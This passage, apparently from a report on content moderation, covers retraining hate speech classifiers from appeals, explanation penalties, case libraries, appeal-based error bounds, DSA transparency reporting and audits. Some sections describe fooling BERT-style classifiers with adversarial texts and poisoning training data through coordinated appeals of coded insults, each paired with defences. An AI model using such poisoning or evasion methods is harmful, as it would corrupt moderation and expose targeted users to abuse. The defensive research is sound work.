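| The classifier has seen few posts that report slurs | The training data |
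| Too many harmless posts score just above the cut-off | The threshold, at the price of more misses |
| The written policy has no exception for reported slurs | The policy text |
| The examples in a language model's prompt are all attacks | The prompt examples |
| A reviewer banned a harmless item | The list of banned items |

The fifth step needs a test set that grows with the system. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) describes a tool for people who write moderation prompts. When a prompt fails on a comment, the tool helps the writer explore similar comments, generates new test cases and suggests changes to the prompt. The failures stay in the test set, so the writer will notice if a later edit brings back an old mistake.

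### Retraining on texts that fooled the last model

Developers can find a classifier's mistakes without waiting for appeals. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) paid 20 trained annotators to write texts that would fool a hate speech classifier. The first classifier was trained on 11 public datasets with about 469,000 entries. After each round, the team added the new texts to the training data, trained a new classifier and asked the annotators to fool it.

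| Round | Texts written | Share that fooled the classifier | Classifier's macro-F1 on the final round's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,157 | 54.7% | 60.9 |
| 2 | 9,996 | 34.3% | 60.9 |
| 3 | 9,950 | 27.8% | 74.8 |
| 4 | 10,152 | 27.7% | 76.0 |

The error rate barely fell in the last round, but that probably understates the progress, because the annotators were also getting better at fooling the classifier. On HateCheck, accuracy rose from 60% for the first classifier to 95% for the last. Perspective, the best of four systems in an earlier HateCheck evaluation, had reached 77%. HateCheck wasn't a fully independent test, because the annotators' instructions for the second round targeted some of the same weaknesses.

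From the second round on, annotators made half of the texts by slightly editing other texts so that the correct label reversed. For example, an annotator could turn an attack into a harmless post by changing its target, negating it, or quoting it and commenting on it. The bus post would pair well with "You're a [slur]", because a classifier that has to label both correctly can't rely on the slur alone.

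The rounds also show why developers should test on old cases. The second classifier correctly labeled 91% of HateCheck's hateful sentences but only 67% of the harmless ones, fewer than the first classifier had. A platform that looked only at overall accuracy would have released it as an improvement. By the fourth round, accuracy on the harmless sentences had reached 93%.

Training on the newest mistakes alone works badly. A classifier trained only on the first round scored 92 on that round's test and 48 on the third round's. Vidgen and colleagues got steadier results by keeping all the old data and repeating the new examples many times, so that the old data didn't outweigh them. They also found that a classifier could learn the habits of particular annotators, and its performance dropped substantially on texts by people whose work wasn't in the training data. A platform whose corrections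 all come from a few reviewers should expect the same problem.

*Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024) applied the method to German, collecting 10,996 examples over four rounds. Rounds in which people wrote the examples by hand improved the classifier more than the others, but combining collection methods improved it more consistently.

These annotators invented their texts, 54% of which were hateful, so the test scores probably overstate the classifiers' precision on a platform. Successful appeals are a useful complement because they supply real posts, though almost only ones that the platform wrongly removed.

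### Adding harmless posts about the same groups

A classifier can learn to treat the word "gay" as a sign of abuse if most of the training posts that contain it are abusive. In 2018, Dixon and colleagues proposed correcting this by balancing the training data with enough harmless posts mentioning each identity group that the group's name no longer predicts the label. Posts restored after successful appeals are a natural source of such examples.

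Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested balancing of this kind on a BERT classifier trained on public comments. For each set of groups, they added up how far each group's false positive rate was from the average. Balancing cut this total from 5.8 to 3.1 percentage points for Christians, Muslims and Jews, but raised it from 0.5 to 2.4 for Black and white people. None of the other standard methods they tried improved every measure for every set of groups either.

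The results don't cover slurs. Wang and colleagues left out comments that refer to a group by a slur, because a slur can reasonably count as direct evidence of toxicity. That assumption is wrong for the bus post, so to correct the classifier the platform would have to add harmless posts that contain the slur itself, such as reports, court records and questions about its meaning.

### Correcting the explanation

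A reversal usually shows only that the classifier's answer was wrong. Developers can also use feedback about which words it wrongly relied on. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) surveys such methods, in which people see explanations of a model's decisions and give feedback that developers use to update the model.

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, built the correction into training. They picked 25 identity words, such as "Muslim" and "black", that a simple classifier had given high weights. For each identity word in a training post, they calculated its importance *φ*. This is the average fall in the hate score when they blank out the word, measured over versions of the post in which a language model has rewritten the neighbouring words. The classifier then learned by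 minimizing

loss = classification error + *α* × the sum of *φ*(*w*)² over the identity words *w* in the post,

where *α* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose *α* is 0.1 and "Muslim" has an importance of 2. The penalty is 0.1 × 2² = 0.4. If the importance falls to 0.5, the penalty falls to 0.025. Squaring punishes heavy reliance on a word far more than slight reliance, and it also discourages the classifier from treating the word as strong evidence that a post is harmless.

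Kennedy and colleagues trained the classifiers on posts from Gab and tested them on new Gab posts and on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that mentioned the same groups and contained no hate speech except in quotations. In *Reproducibility Report* (2021), Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick repeated most of the experiments.

| Method | F1 on Gab posts, original | Articles judged harmless, original | F1 on Gab posts, repeat | Articles judged harmless, repeat |
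|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9% | 77.8% | 60.1% | 70.5% |
| Identity words deleted | 63.4% | 89.8% | 57.8% | 84.4% |
| Penalty, *α* = 0.1 | 69.5% | 83.2% | 64.2% | 74.6% |
| Penalty, *α* = 1 | 66.7% | 90.1% | – | – |

Ordinary BERT flagged more than a fifth of the harmless articles. Deleting the identity words from every text roughly halved that share, but the classifier then missed more hate speech because the texts no longer showed whom a post attacked. In the original experiment, the strong penalty reduced false flags on the articles just as much and hurt performance on the Gab posts much less. The word "Muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking of the most influential words, while words such as "poisoned" and "blamed" rose.

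Scores were lower throughout in the repeat experiment, but the weaker penalty still helped on Gab. On a second dataset, from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, Kennedy and colleagues had reported that the strong penalty raised the share of articles judged harmless from 92.3% to 95.4%, but Purohit and colleagues found that it fell from 91.9% to 90.9%. Scores also varied by several points between training runs, so the method is promising on strongly biased data but unproven where the bias is already small.

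A fixed word list can limit a classifier's accuracy. *Power of Explanations* (2022) describes an alternative that applies the restrictions on words only after a first period of training. The resulting classifier was more accurate than one trained under a hand-made list from the start, possibly because a permanent list stops the classifier from finding the best solution.

Later tools let people edit explanations directly. In Lee, Kadakia and colleagues' *XMD* (2022), a user clicks a word to add it to the explanation or remove it, and the tool retrains the classifier with a penalty for departing from the edited explanation. Two graduate students took about 60 seconds per example with the tool and about 110 seconds when they marked the important words from scratch.

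The results on hate speech were mixed. For this test, the team simulated annotator feedback by removing a list of identity words. In one version, accuracy rose from 64.5% to 67.9% on Gab posts and fell from 88.2% to 86.3% on another collection. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a similar platform, IFAN, where balanced feedback raised BERT's precision on posts about Jewish people from 0.95 to 0.97. Mosca (2024), in *Explainable AI for the Human-Centric Development of NLP Models*, presents IFAN as a way for annotators to control a model that is already in use.

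Marked words may help most when corrections are scarce, as they are when a new kind of mistake first appears. Saha and colleagues trained classifiers on only a few posts from each new dataset. The classifiers that also used predictions of which words were important scored about 7% higher in macro-F1 than ordinary BERT.

For the bus post, a penalty on the slur would be the wrong correction because it would also lower the score of the insulting reply. An editing tool is better because it lets the reviewer leave the slur's effect on the score unchanged and add "called me" as a reason to consider the post harmless.

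Training may correct a classifier's explanations without removing its bias. Wang and colleagues checked for this after penalizing reliance on identity words. The training reduced several kinds of bias, usually with little or no loss of accuracy, and occlusion could still reveal the remaining biased predictions. Attention-based explanations became much less useful for finding them, especially when the team had used attention for the correction. Developers should therefore check a corrected classifier with a different explanation method from the one they used in training.

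They also shouldn't choose between classifiers by comparing explanations. Swapping the identity words in a set of posts and measuring how much the scores change is simpler and worked better in the same study.

### Changing the policy or the cases without retraining

A platform that uses a language model to apply a written policy can respond to the bus post by adding a sentence to the policy: "Users may describe slurs that other people have used against them." In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a nine-billion-parameter model to apply written policies. The right label for a post in the training data depended on the policy supplied with it, so the model had to learn to follow whichever policy it received. Across seven kinds of harm, it was at least as accurate as leading models of the time that were about 100 times larger, and it runs on a single consumer graphics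 card. The researchers leave learning from appeals to future work.

A language model can also help to write the policy. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026), a model starts from a short description of the problem, searches the web, extracts rules and sorts them into a document. Smaller models moderated better with the resulting policies than with a bare definition or a few examples. In several areas, the generated policies provided much of the benefit of an expert's policy. Somebody still has to decide whether the rules suit the platform, and the platform's own reversed decisions are better evidence of that than web pages.

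Editing the policy text doesn't guarantee different decisions. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed. At least five people from the relevant community had judged each post. No system reliably agreed with these judges, and all did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities. Only the systems that receive their policy in the prompt could respond to new definitions, and the definitions changed the systems' stated reasons more than their decisions.

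A developer who adds an exception for reported slurs and then reads a few of the model's explanations could easily believe that the fix has worked, because the explanations might cite the exception even while the model keeps removing the posts. To check the fix, the developer has to count how many of those posts the model still removes. The systems tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, are well behind today's best, which may follow definitions more closely.

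Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, point out that a platform's policy is only one layer of instructions, and that the company that built the model has usually added its own, which take priority. They recommend testing how sensitive the decisions are to the wording of the prompt, and using language models only to assist human moderators, because a model can't take responsibility for a decision that someone contests. Their argument is about governance and they report no experiment, but Chance and Chang's results support the call for testing.

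Another approach replaces the policy text with decided cases. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CaseLaw, a four-stage system they built at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu.

1. A model extracts the suspicious phrases, main claim, topic and type of expression from a new post.
2. The system finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000.
3. Each of these cases votes for its own label, but only if its similarity to the post reaches a threshold set for that case.
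4. The label with the most votes wins. If no case qualifies, the post goes to a person.

The platform can change a rule in CaseLaw by relabeling the affected cases, without retraining the model. Lu and colleagues tested this on 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, sorted into four levels of risk. New exceptions to the rules changed the correct label for 10,000 of them. CaseLaw's average precision across the four levels fell from 84.6% to 82.9%, while that of a conventionally trained model fell from 77.2% to 65.1%. Retraining the conventional model on the new labels would presumably recover some of the loss.

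CaseLaw still needs people. If the new exceptions affect a fifth of the library, as they did in the dataset, experts have to find and relabel about 8,000 cases. One corrected case has only one vote among up to 16. If the posts most similar to the bus post are all attacks, adding it to the library as a harmless case will change nothing, and the platform will need several harmless cases of reported slurs. Those cases need high thresholds, or they could count as votes for leaving up insults that mention a bus.

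### How corrections can make the classifier worse

Successful appeals give developers an unrepresentative sample of posts. Researchers call this problem selective labels, because correct answers exist only for the cases that somebody chose to check. In the earlier example of one million posts, the platform removed 9,900 harmless posts and missed 1,000 abusive ones. If a tenth of the users whose harmless posts were removed appeal successfully, the developers receive 990 harmless posts with high scores. They receive none of the missed abusive posts unless other users report those posts, because the writers have no reason to complain.

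A classifier that learns only from those 990 posts will tend to lower its scores for everything that resembles them. It will remove fewer harmless posts and miss more abusive ones. The number of successful appeals will fall, so the developers will think the system has improved.

The usual remedy is to have people check a random sample of all posts, including those that nobody removed, reported or appealed. The sample also helps measure the error rate, since appeals alone give only loose limits on it. But people have to check many posts to find each miss. In the example, the platform left up 981,100 posts, and a random 5,000 of them would contain about five abusive ones.

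Sampling by score finds more missed abuse. Suppose 10,000 of the posts left up scored between 0.50 and 0.80, and 600 of the 1,000 misses are among them. Checking 5,000 of those posts would find about 300 misses. The developers can then check another 1,000 from the remaining 971,100, and weight each post in the first group as two and each in the second as about 971. Without the weights, the classifier would learn that abuse is far more common than it is. Texts written to fool the classifier, like those of Vidgen and colleagues' annotators, help with abuse that scores so low that samples would rarely include it.

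A group could also corrupt the training data deliberately by coordinating appeals. It could post a coded insult 500 times, appeal every removal and claim that the word is innocent. If reviewers who don't know the code accept a fifth of the appeals, 100 attacks enter the training data as harmless posts. Repeating new examples during training makes this worse. Vidgen and colleagues counted each text from their second round 100 times when training their third classifier. At that setting, the 100 attacks would count as 10,000.

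The platform can limit the damage by treating near-identical posts as one example and capping how many examples any account can contribute. Lu and colleagues similarly recommend keeping the cases in their library distinct, because many near-copies can amplify a labelling error and overwhelm a vote. The person who checks the label should know the group's slang. Developers also need a test set of known attacks that appeals cannot change, to notice if a new version starts to allow those attacks.

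Meta's circuit breaker counts successful appeals, so a flood of rejected ones won't trip it. But even a short pause in blocking the most dangerous material could do serious harm, so that material should stay blocked while reviewers look again.

Even without outside pressure, reviewers can spoil the data by repeating the classifier's mistakes. In the earlier example of 1,000 appeals, the reviewer who saw the verdict upheld 805 removals, and 147 of those posts were harmless. If the developers add all 805 to the training data as confirmed abuse, 18% of the new labels will be wrong, and each will reinforce the mistake that produced it. With the reviewer who judged afresh, 45 of 675 labels would be wrong, or about 7%.

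This is why step 3 includes a blind check. Where a platform can't check every label, it can check a sample. In each of five rounds, Lu and colleagues had reviewers recheck a random 10% of the labels without seeing the earlier answers, and required relabelling unless agreement exceeded 95%.

A language model may be a poor substitute for the blind reviewer. When Wang and colleagues asked a small model to identify biased decisions, it flagged only 86 of 4,000, and those were less biased on average than the ones it didn't flag. A larger model did better, but still worse than a simple measure of how much each decision depended on identity words.

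Rules change too, so a label can become wrong although nobody made a mistake. If a platform first banned every use of a slur and later allowed people to report that someone had used one, its old training data will contain many posts like the bus post labelled as abusive. Each label should therefore be recorded with the version of the rule used to assign it. When the rule changes, the developers can then find the affected labels in both the training and test sets and have people redo them. If the test set keeps its old labels, a classifier that correctly follows the new rule will score badly.

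Small exceptions accumulate in a written policy as well. In OpenAI's early tests, policies of about a page worked best, so a platform can't add a sentence for every reversal. It has to find reversals with the same cause and write one exception to cover them.

The last problem is privacy. Someone who appeals the removal of the bus post tells the platform about a personal experience and probably reveals their ethnicity or religion. Appeals about hacked accounts may include identity documents. Reports can pose a greater privacy risk, because the abusive post may contain private information. Kiritchenko and colleagues cite the game developer Zoe Quinn, who had to leave home after someone posted her address on Twitter. If a platform copies a post like that into its training data, annotators and contractors will see the address.

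Much of this material doesn't need to reach the classifier. The developers can train on the post and its corrected label without the user's explanation and evidence. They can replace usernames and links with neutral markers, as Vidgen and colleagues did with the public datasets, though a bus route or a school can still identify someone. A safer option is to have annotators write a new post that poses the same difficulty, such as "A woman in the shop called my brother a [slur]." Vidgen's annotators never copied a post from a website, even when real posts inspired theirs.

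A post is easier to delete from a case library than from a trained classifier. If the writer of the bus post asks the platform to delete it, removing the case from the library also ends its influence on later decisions. If a classifier has learned from the post, the post continues to influence its decisions until the developers retrain it without the post.

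## Measuring errors and deciding who answers for them

Once developers have corrected a classifier, they need to know whether it now makes fewer mistakes. Appeals provide some evidence, because a reversal is usually the platform's admission that it removed a post wrongly, but few users appeal, and those who do aren't typical of the rest. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) work out what appeals can still prove despite these limits.

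### What appeal records can prove

In the earlier example of a million posts, the platform removed 18,900, and 9,900 of those broke no rule. Suppose that 5% of the people who lost a harmless post appeal, and 80% of those appeals succeed. Of the people whose removed posts were abusive, 2% appeal, and 10% of those appeals succeed.

| | Removed | Appealed | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts | 9,900 | 495 | 396 |
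| Abusive posts | 9,000 | 180 | 18 |
| All removed posts | 18,900 | 675 | 414 |

The reversal rate is 61% (414 of 675 appeals), but reversals make up only 2.2% of all removals. The true error rate is 52%, and the reversal rate is close to it only by luck. If 20% of the abusive posters had appealed instead of 2%, the reversal rate would have fallen to 25%, although the classifier would have made the same mistakes. The 2.2% figure is far too low an estimate of the error rate because 95% of the people with a good case never appealed.

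The count of reversals is still useful as a minimum. Let *D* be the number of removals, *R* the number that the platform reversed on appeal, and *ε* the share of those reversals that weren't real admissions of error, such as abusive posts restored by mistake. At least (1 − *ε*)*R* removals were then wrongful. Suppose the platform declared in advance that no more than a share *b* of its removals would be wrong, which is its error budget. It has missed that target if

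(1 − *ε*)*R*/*D* > *b*.

In the example, *ε* is 18/414, or 4.3%, so the left side is 396/18,900, or 2.1%. That refutes a declared budget of 2% but not one of 3%, even though the system is wrong more than half the time.

The minimum holds no matter who chooses to appeal, although it is lower if people with good cases stay silent. The number of reversals can only grow, so a platform doesn't have to wait until the appeal period ends to find that it has exceeded its error budget. In the paper's illustration, a platform heading for 47,000 reversals out of a million removals would exceed a 3% budget once about 64% of those reversals had arrived.

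A real platform doesn't know *ε*, but it can calculate the break-even value at which the finding would be overturned, 1 − *bD*/*R*. In the example this is 8.7%, so the finding fails only if 36 or more of the 414 reversals weren't real admissions. A reviewer who didn't know how the appeals had ended could recheck all 414 in about three and a half hours, at thirty seconds each.

The check depends on four main assumptions:

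- Every reversal belongs to one of the removals in *D*. A platform that divides December's reversals by December's removals breaks this rule, because some of the reversals concern posts it removed in November.
- The platform counts each removal only once, however many times the user appealed.
- The second reviewer used the same evidence, the same version of the rule and the same standard of proof as the first decision.
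- The platform fixed the error budget before it saw the results, and meant it to apply to this set of removals.

The third assumption excludes many deserved reversals. If a user proves that a hacker wrote a post, the first decision may have been right on the evidence available at the time. Meta's promised text box and file uploads should therefore lead to more of these excluded reversals. The bus post would count, because the words "called me" were in it from the start.

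"Wrongful" here means contrary to the platform's own rule. If the rule banned every use of a slur, even in posts reporting that someone had used it, removing the bus post would be correct and appeal records could not reveal a problem.

Agarwal and colleagues report no data, so nobody yet knows how often real records would meet these conditions. They expect mismatched records to be the most likely cause when the check finds a breach, and they recommend ruling that out first.

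### What the check cannot show

Passing the check does not prove that moderation is good, and a platform can pass by treating users worse. If reviewers in the example granted 70% of the deserving appeals instead of 80%, genuine reversals would drop to about 347, or 1.8% of removals. The platform would seem to be within its 2% budget because it had wrongly rejected 49 more appeals. A platform that let users appeal only 1% of removals could never exceed a 2% budget. Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to label such results uninformative instead of reporting that they found no problem.

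The check also fails when everyone makes the same mistake. If the classifier, the appeal reviewer and the staff who estimate precision all treat any slur as an attack, the bus post stays down and appears in the statistics as a correct removal.

Agarwal and colleagues first built a check that compares the two sources and raises an alarm when genuine reversals exceed the highest number of errors that a random sample of removals allows. They found that it doesn't detect bad moderation. Genuine reversals can't outnumber wrongful removals, so the alarm can go off only if the sample's upper limit is below the true number of wrongful removals or one of the assumptions is false. In the example, a good sample would put the error rate near 52%, far above the 2% reversal rate. If moderation got worse and the sample tracked the change, the alarm still wouldn't go off. It can, however, detect bad records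 and bad samples, which is useful.

User reports set a similar limit on recall. A confirmed miss is a post that the platform left up and later removed after a report, on the same evidence. If *T* is the number of correct removals and *C* the number of confirmed misses, recall is at most *T*/(*T* + *C*), once *C* is reduced to account for reports the platform upheld by mistake. The platform in the example can't observe *T*, and its appeal records show only that *T* is at most 18,900 − 396 = 18,504. Using that limit, it would need about 974 confirmed misses to refute a claim of 95% recall, out of only 1,000 misses in total. The claim is false, because true recall is 90%, but this check would almost never expose it.

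The recall check works much better when precision is high, because *T* is then close to *D*. It also requires *D* to cover every way the platform removes abuse, which Agarwal and colleagues consider the check's weakest point. These may include several classifiers, sweeps of old posts and account bans, and leaving one out makes recall look worse than it is.

### What platforms must publish about accuracy

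Under the DSA, platforms must publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, and the largest must break them down by official EU language. A 2024 regulation added a common template for platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall on automatically removed content, along with the method behind each number. The first reports in this format were due in late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026).

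Neither the law nor the template defines how to calculate accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues identify three ways to calculate it that the text allows, and these give very different results for the classifier in the example.

| Basis for the figure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of removals that no appeal reversed | 97.8% |
| Share of removals that reviewers judge correct in a random sample | About 48% |
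| A description in words | No number |

The first approach takes almost no extra work, since the platform already has the records, but the figure improves whenever the platform rejects more appeals. The error check is also circular, because the budget and the evidence used to check it come from the same count.

Platforms' early reports used incompatible measures. Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025), in *From Reports to Reality*, found that Instagram reported an "automation overturn rate" of 8.4%, while TikTok reported an accuracy of 98.6% and an error rate of 1.4%. These figures don't show that Instagram's systems were six times worse, because an overturn rate could be a share of appeals or a share of removals, which in the example are 61% and 2.2%.

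The team also compared Instagram's reports with the public database of statements of reasons. Instagram reported nearly 18 million account terminations in one period, while the database had 12.6 million. For the next period, Instagram reported 18.5 million and the database had 23.7 million. Different definitions may explain some of the gap, since Instagram wrote of "terminations" in one place and "restrictions" in the other. Still, a company whose two official counts differ by millions would struggle to show that every reversal matches one of its removals. These figures predate the common template, though inconsistent data remains a problem.

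Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, shows what outsiders can and can't infer about moderation errors without a direct estimate of precision. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in one quarter, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. This suggests Meta had begun to remove more innocent posts, but the data aren't enough to tell how many more, because some groups are much more willing to appeal than others.

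Davy, a former data scientist on the safety team at the design company Canva, argues that the law required companies to publish the wrong numbers. When drafting it, the Commission asked companies what they already published, and the final list closely resembles their answers. In 2019, experts commissioned by Facebook had recommended publishing precision and recall. Meta now partly meets this criticism by publishing precision, though only as an average across all its rules.

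The DSA doesn't require platforms to set error targets in advance, so even a perfect report would only describe past performance, with no target to judge it against. Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms declare precision and recall targets for each policy area, market and language, and publish them with the counts of reversals and confirmed misses. They admit that a platform could choose a target too lax to miss, and suggest requiring it to publish its internal target. Small languages are a harder problem, because a platform may remove too few posts in them to estimate precision well.

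Even if a platform set an error target for hate speech in English, the bus post would be hidden among thousands of real attacks unless the platform also recorded which posts quote a slur.

### Yearly audits

The DSA also requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services each year and to pay an outside firm to audit their compliance. The second round of audits, in 2024 and 2025, covered 23 services, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*.

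*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first audits of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. The auditors used a standard from financial auditing, inspecting documents, interviewing managers, watching procedures and sometimes repeating them. This works for financial controls, because a control that functions today will probably function tomorrow. But a classifier's behaviour can change with a new version or when users change how they write, even if its documentation is still in order.

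The law requires audit evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable, but it leaves the auditor to judge how much is enough. Solarova and colleagues accept that very rigid rules wouldn't suit every platform, but they found large differences in how auditors tested the same duties. Their study covered recommendations, advertising and the protection of minors. Audits of abuse moderation could be better, though the same firms carry them out under the same standard.

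An auditor who relies on a platform's explanations may also approve false ones. The team cites earlier research in which TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only whether TikTok gave reasons would have missed these errors.

Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors create simulated users and record how the system treats them. For abusive language, an auditor could submit the bus post, a version with the roles reversed, and the insulting reply, then repeat the test with other slurs and languages. Without the platform's cooperation, the test accounts would soon be banned.

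Auditors also need to read real decisions. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) is a proposal for auditing content samples in which the choice of sample determines which errors an auditor can find. A sample of what is online after moderation contains the abuse the platform missed but none of the posts it wrongly removed, whereas a sample taken before moderation contains both.

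One person could read a random 1,000 of the 18,900 removals in a little over eight hours, and that sample would put the error rate within about three percentage points of 52%. This would reveal far more than the appeal records do, provided that the reader knows the rule and sees enough context to apply it. To measure how much abuse was missed, the auditor would also need to sample the posts left up.

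Auditors sometimes contradict the company that pays them. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub had again refused to introduce site-wide age checks. An honest audit can therefore identify a failure without ending it, and the Commission still has to act on the finding.

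### Who answers for a wrongful removal

Suppose the platform that removed the bus post rented its classifier from another company and had a contractor's staff review the appeal. The developer could blame the platform's threshold, the platform could blame the developer's training data, and the reviewer could blame the five seconds allowed for each post.

*Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) describes the relationships between platforms, their suppliers and moderators. Platforms hold most of the power because they control the product, the policies, the data and the technical systems. They buy labour from outsourcing firms such as Accenture and TaskUs, and software from AI companies such as OpenAI and Hive. A typical outsourced moderator reviews hundreds of items a day for low pay and has to memorize complex policies that often change.

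Responsibility should follow control, since only the party that controls something can repair it.

| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data, built-in instructions, updates | Known weaknesses, and warning customers before a change |
| Platform | Rules, threshold, choice of model, staffing, appeals | Every decision, to the user |
| Reviewer | One judgement, within the time allowed | Applying the rule honestly to what the screen shows |
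| Regulator | Definitions, inspections, fines | Making the published numbers comparable, and acting on bad ones |

The platform has to answer to the user for the whole decision, even when a supplier made the mistake. Under the DSA, the company that hosts the post must provide the statement of reasons and the complaint procedure, whoever wrote the software. The writer of the bus post has no contract with the supplier and probably doesn't know its name.

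The division of responsibility between the platform and the developer is less clear when the classifier is a general language model. Neumann and colleagues point out that the developer's instructions take priority over the platform's policy, so an update could change how the model treats reported slurs even if the platform's rules stay the same. The platform can protect itself by requiring advance notice of updates in the contract and rerunning a fixed set of test posts after each one.

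Dividing the work can also mean that nobody acts. The Colombian police cartoon was still on Meta's banned list a month after its engineers received an alert. One named person with the authority to suspend a faulty ban would have helped more than another alert.

### Human control beyond a person's approval

Laws often require, and platforms often promise, only that a person will be involved, but a person who clicks "confirm" on every removal controls nothing. A reviewer needs the rule, the context and the user's explanation, enough time to read them, and the power to reverse the decision without a penalty for being slow or disagreeing too often. Somebody also needs the power to correct the classifier.

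The share of decisions that reviewers confirm doesn't show whether they are exercising control, because a 95% confirmation rate is appropriate if the classifier is right 95% of the time. A better test is to slip removals that experts know to be wrongful into the queue. In the earlier example, reviewers who judged afresh restored 85% of the harmless posts, while those who often deferred to the model restored 51%. A platform would easily see that gap with 100 planted mistakes.

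Human control is hardest to arrange for demotion, because users rarely know about it and so rarely appeal. The EU's data protection authorities, in the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), say that a recommender system's choice of what to show people may count as an automated decision under privacy law when it has serious consequences. The guidelines concern personalised feeds, but the same argument could apply to a platform that demotes a user's posts about racism without telling them.

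The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, wants people to decide all appeals. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, its two-part series from July, accept that platforms won't give up automation and that software can spare moderators from reading horrific material all day. But they think automated systems should flag and prioritize posts while people interpret context and handle sensitive cases. They also say companies should regularly check their systems for bias and audit their outside suppliers, and lawmakers shouldn't pass laws that in effect force platforms to automate.

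Cost is a weaker objection to having people decide appeals than it sounds. The European Commission reported in February 2026 that users had appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures since the DSA took effect, and that platforms had reversed 30% of them. At five minutes per appeal, reviewing them all would take about 4,000 full-time staff two years, shared among all the platforms. Meta alone has reported having 40,000 people working on safety and security. Finding reviewers for every language would be harder than paying them, and making appeals easier would increase the number to review.

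EFF's strongest evidence comes from leaked Meta documents, which reported that algorithms for finding terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. This almost certainly means that 77% of the deletions were wrong, since deleting 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts would have removed most Arabic posts from the platform. But the wording allows both readings, which is why reports need to define their error rates. The DSA's breakdown by language wouldn't reveal such a problem today, because it covers only official EU languages and Arabic isn't one.

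The moderation professionals in Blackwell's study also blame the companies' priorities. Blackwell held design workshops with 33 people from technology companies and civil society, ranging from part-time moderators to vice presidents. They agreed that good moderation is principled, consistent, contextual, proactive, transparent and accountable. They said moderation falls short partly because companies underinvest in safety, exploit moderators and try to apply one set of rules to the whole world. A group of 33 can't represent an industry of more than 100,000, and the participants' criticism of employers may reflect who agreed to take part. But they know the work from the inside, as few researchers do, and confidentiality agreements discourage others from speaking.

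Two of their goals, consistency and sensitivity to context, conflict because a system that always treats the same words alike cannot treat the bus post and the insulting reply differently. Reviewers can meet both goals only by asking the same questions about speaker and target for every post, which takes longer than spotting a slur.

### Auditing the system or hearing each appeal

Some researchers think that regulators should hold moderation systems accountable through statistics rather than individual appeals. The example supports this view, since appeals restored 396 of the 9,900 harmless posts, or 4%. An audit of 1,000 removals would show that about half were mistakes, and a correction that halved the classifier's false positives would save 4,950 harmless posts in the next million. Audits can also measure the abuse that nobody reports, and compare error rates between groups that are more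 and less likely to appeal.

Bloch-Wehba, Fernandez and Morar argue that the law should require such audits, and that they need independence, access to the system, publicity and resources. Europe's platform risk assessments lack some of these. ECNL, a legal organisation that supports civil society groups, concludes in *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments under the Digital Services* (2026) that the assessments in their current form are unlikely to give users meaningful transparency or accountability. The trade publication PYMNTS reports that some platforms black out key moderation figures in the published versions, so outsiders can't check them.

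Even with better rules, audits wouldn't inform the writer of the bus post or put the post back online. An auditor reading a sample also can't know what users know, such as that a hacker wrote a post or that a group uses an apparent insult affectionately. Users can supply those facts in appeals, which can also expose a misreading that the platform's staff and its auditors share.

Audits and appeals work best together if an audit's findings lead to remedies for people who never appealed. In the example, 9,504 harmless posts would still be down after every appeal had ended. If an audit found that the classifier couldn't recognise reported slurs, the platform could search its earlier removals for them, have people check the results, restore the harmless posts and delete the strikes. The DSA requires a platform to reverse a decision when a user's complaint shows it was wrong. A similar duty could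 apply when an audit shows that a whole category of decisions was unreliable.
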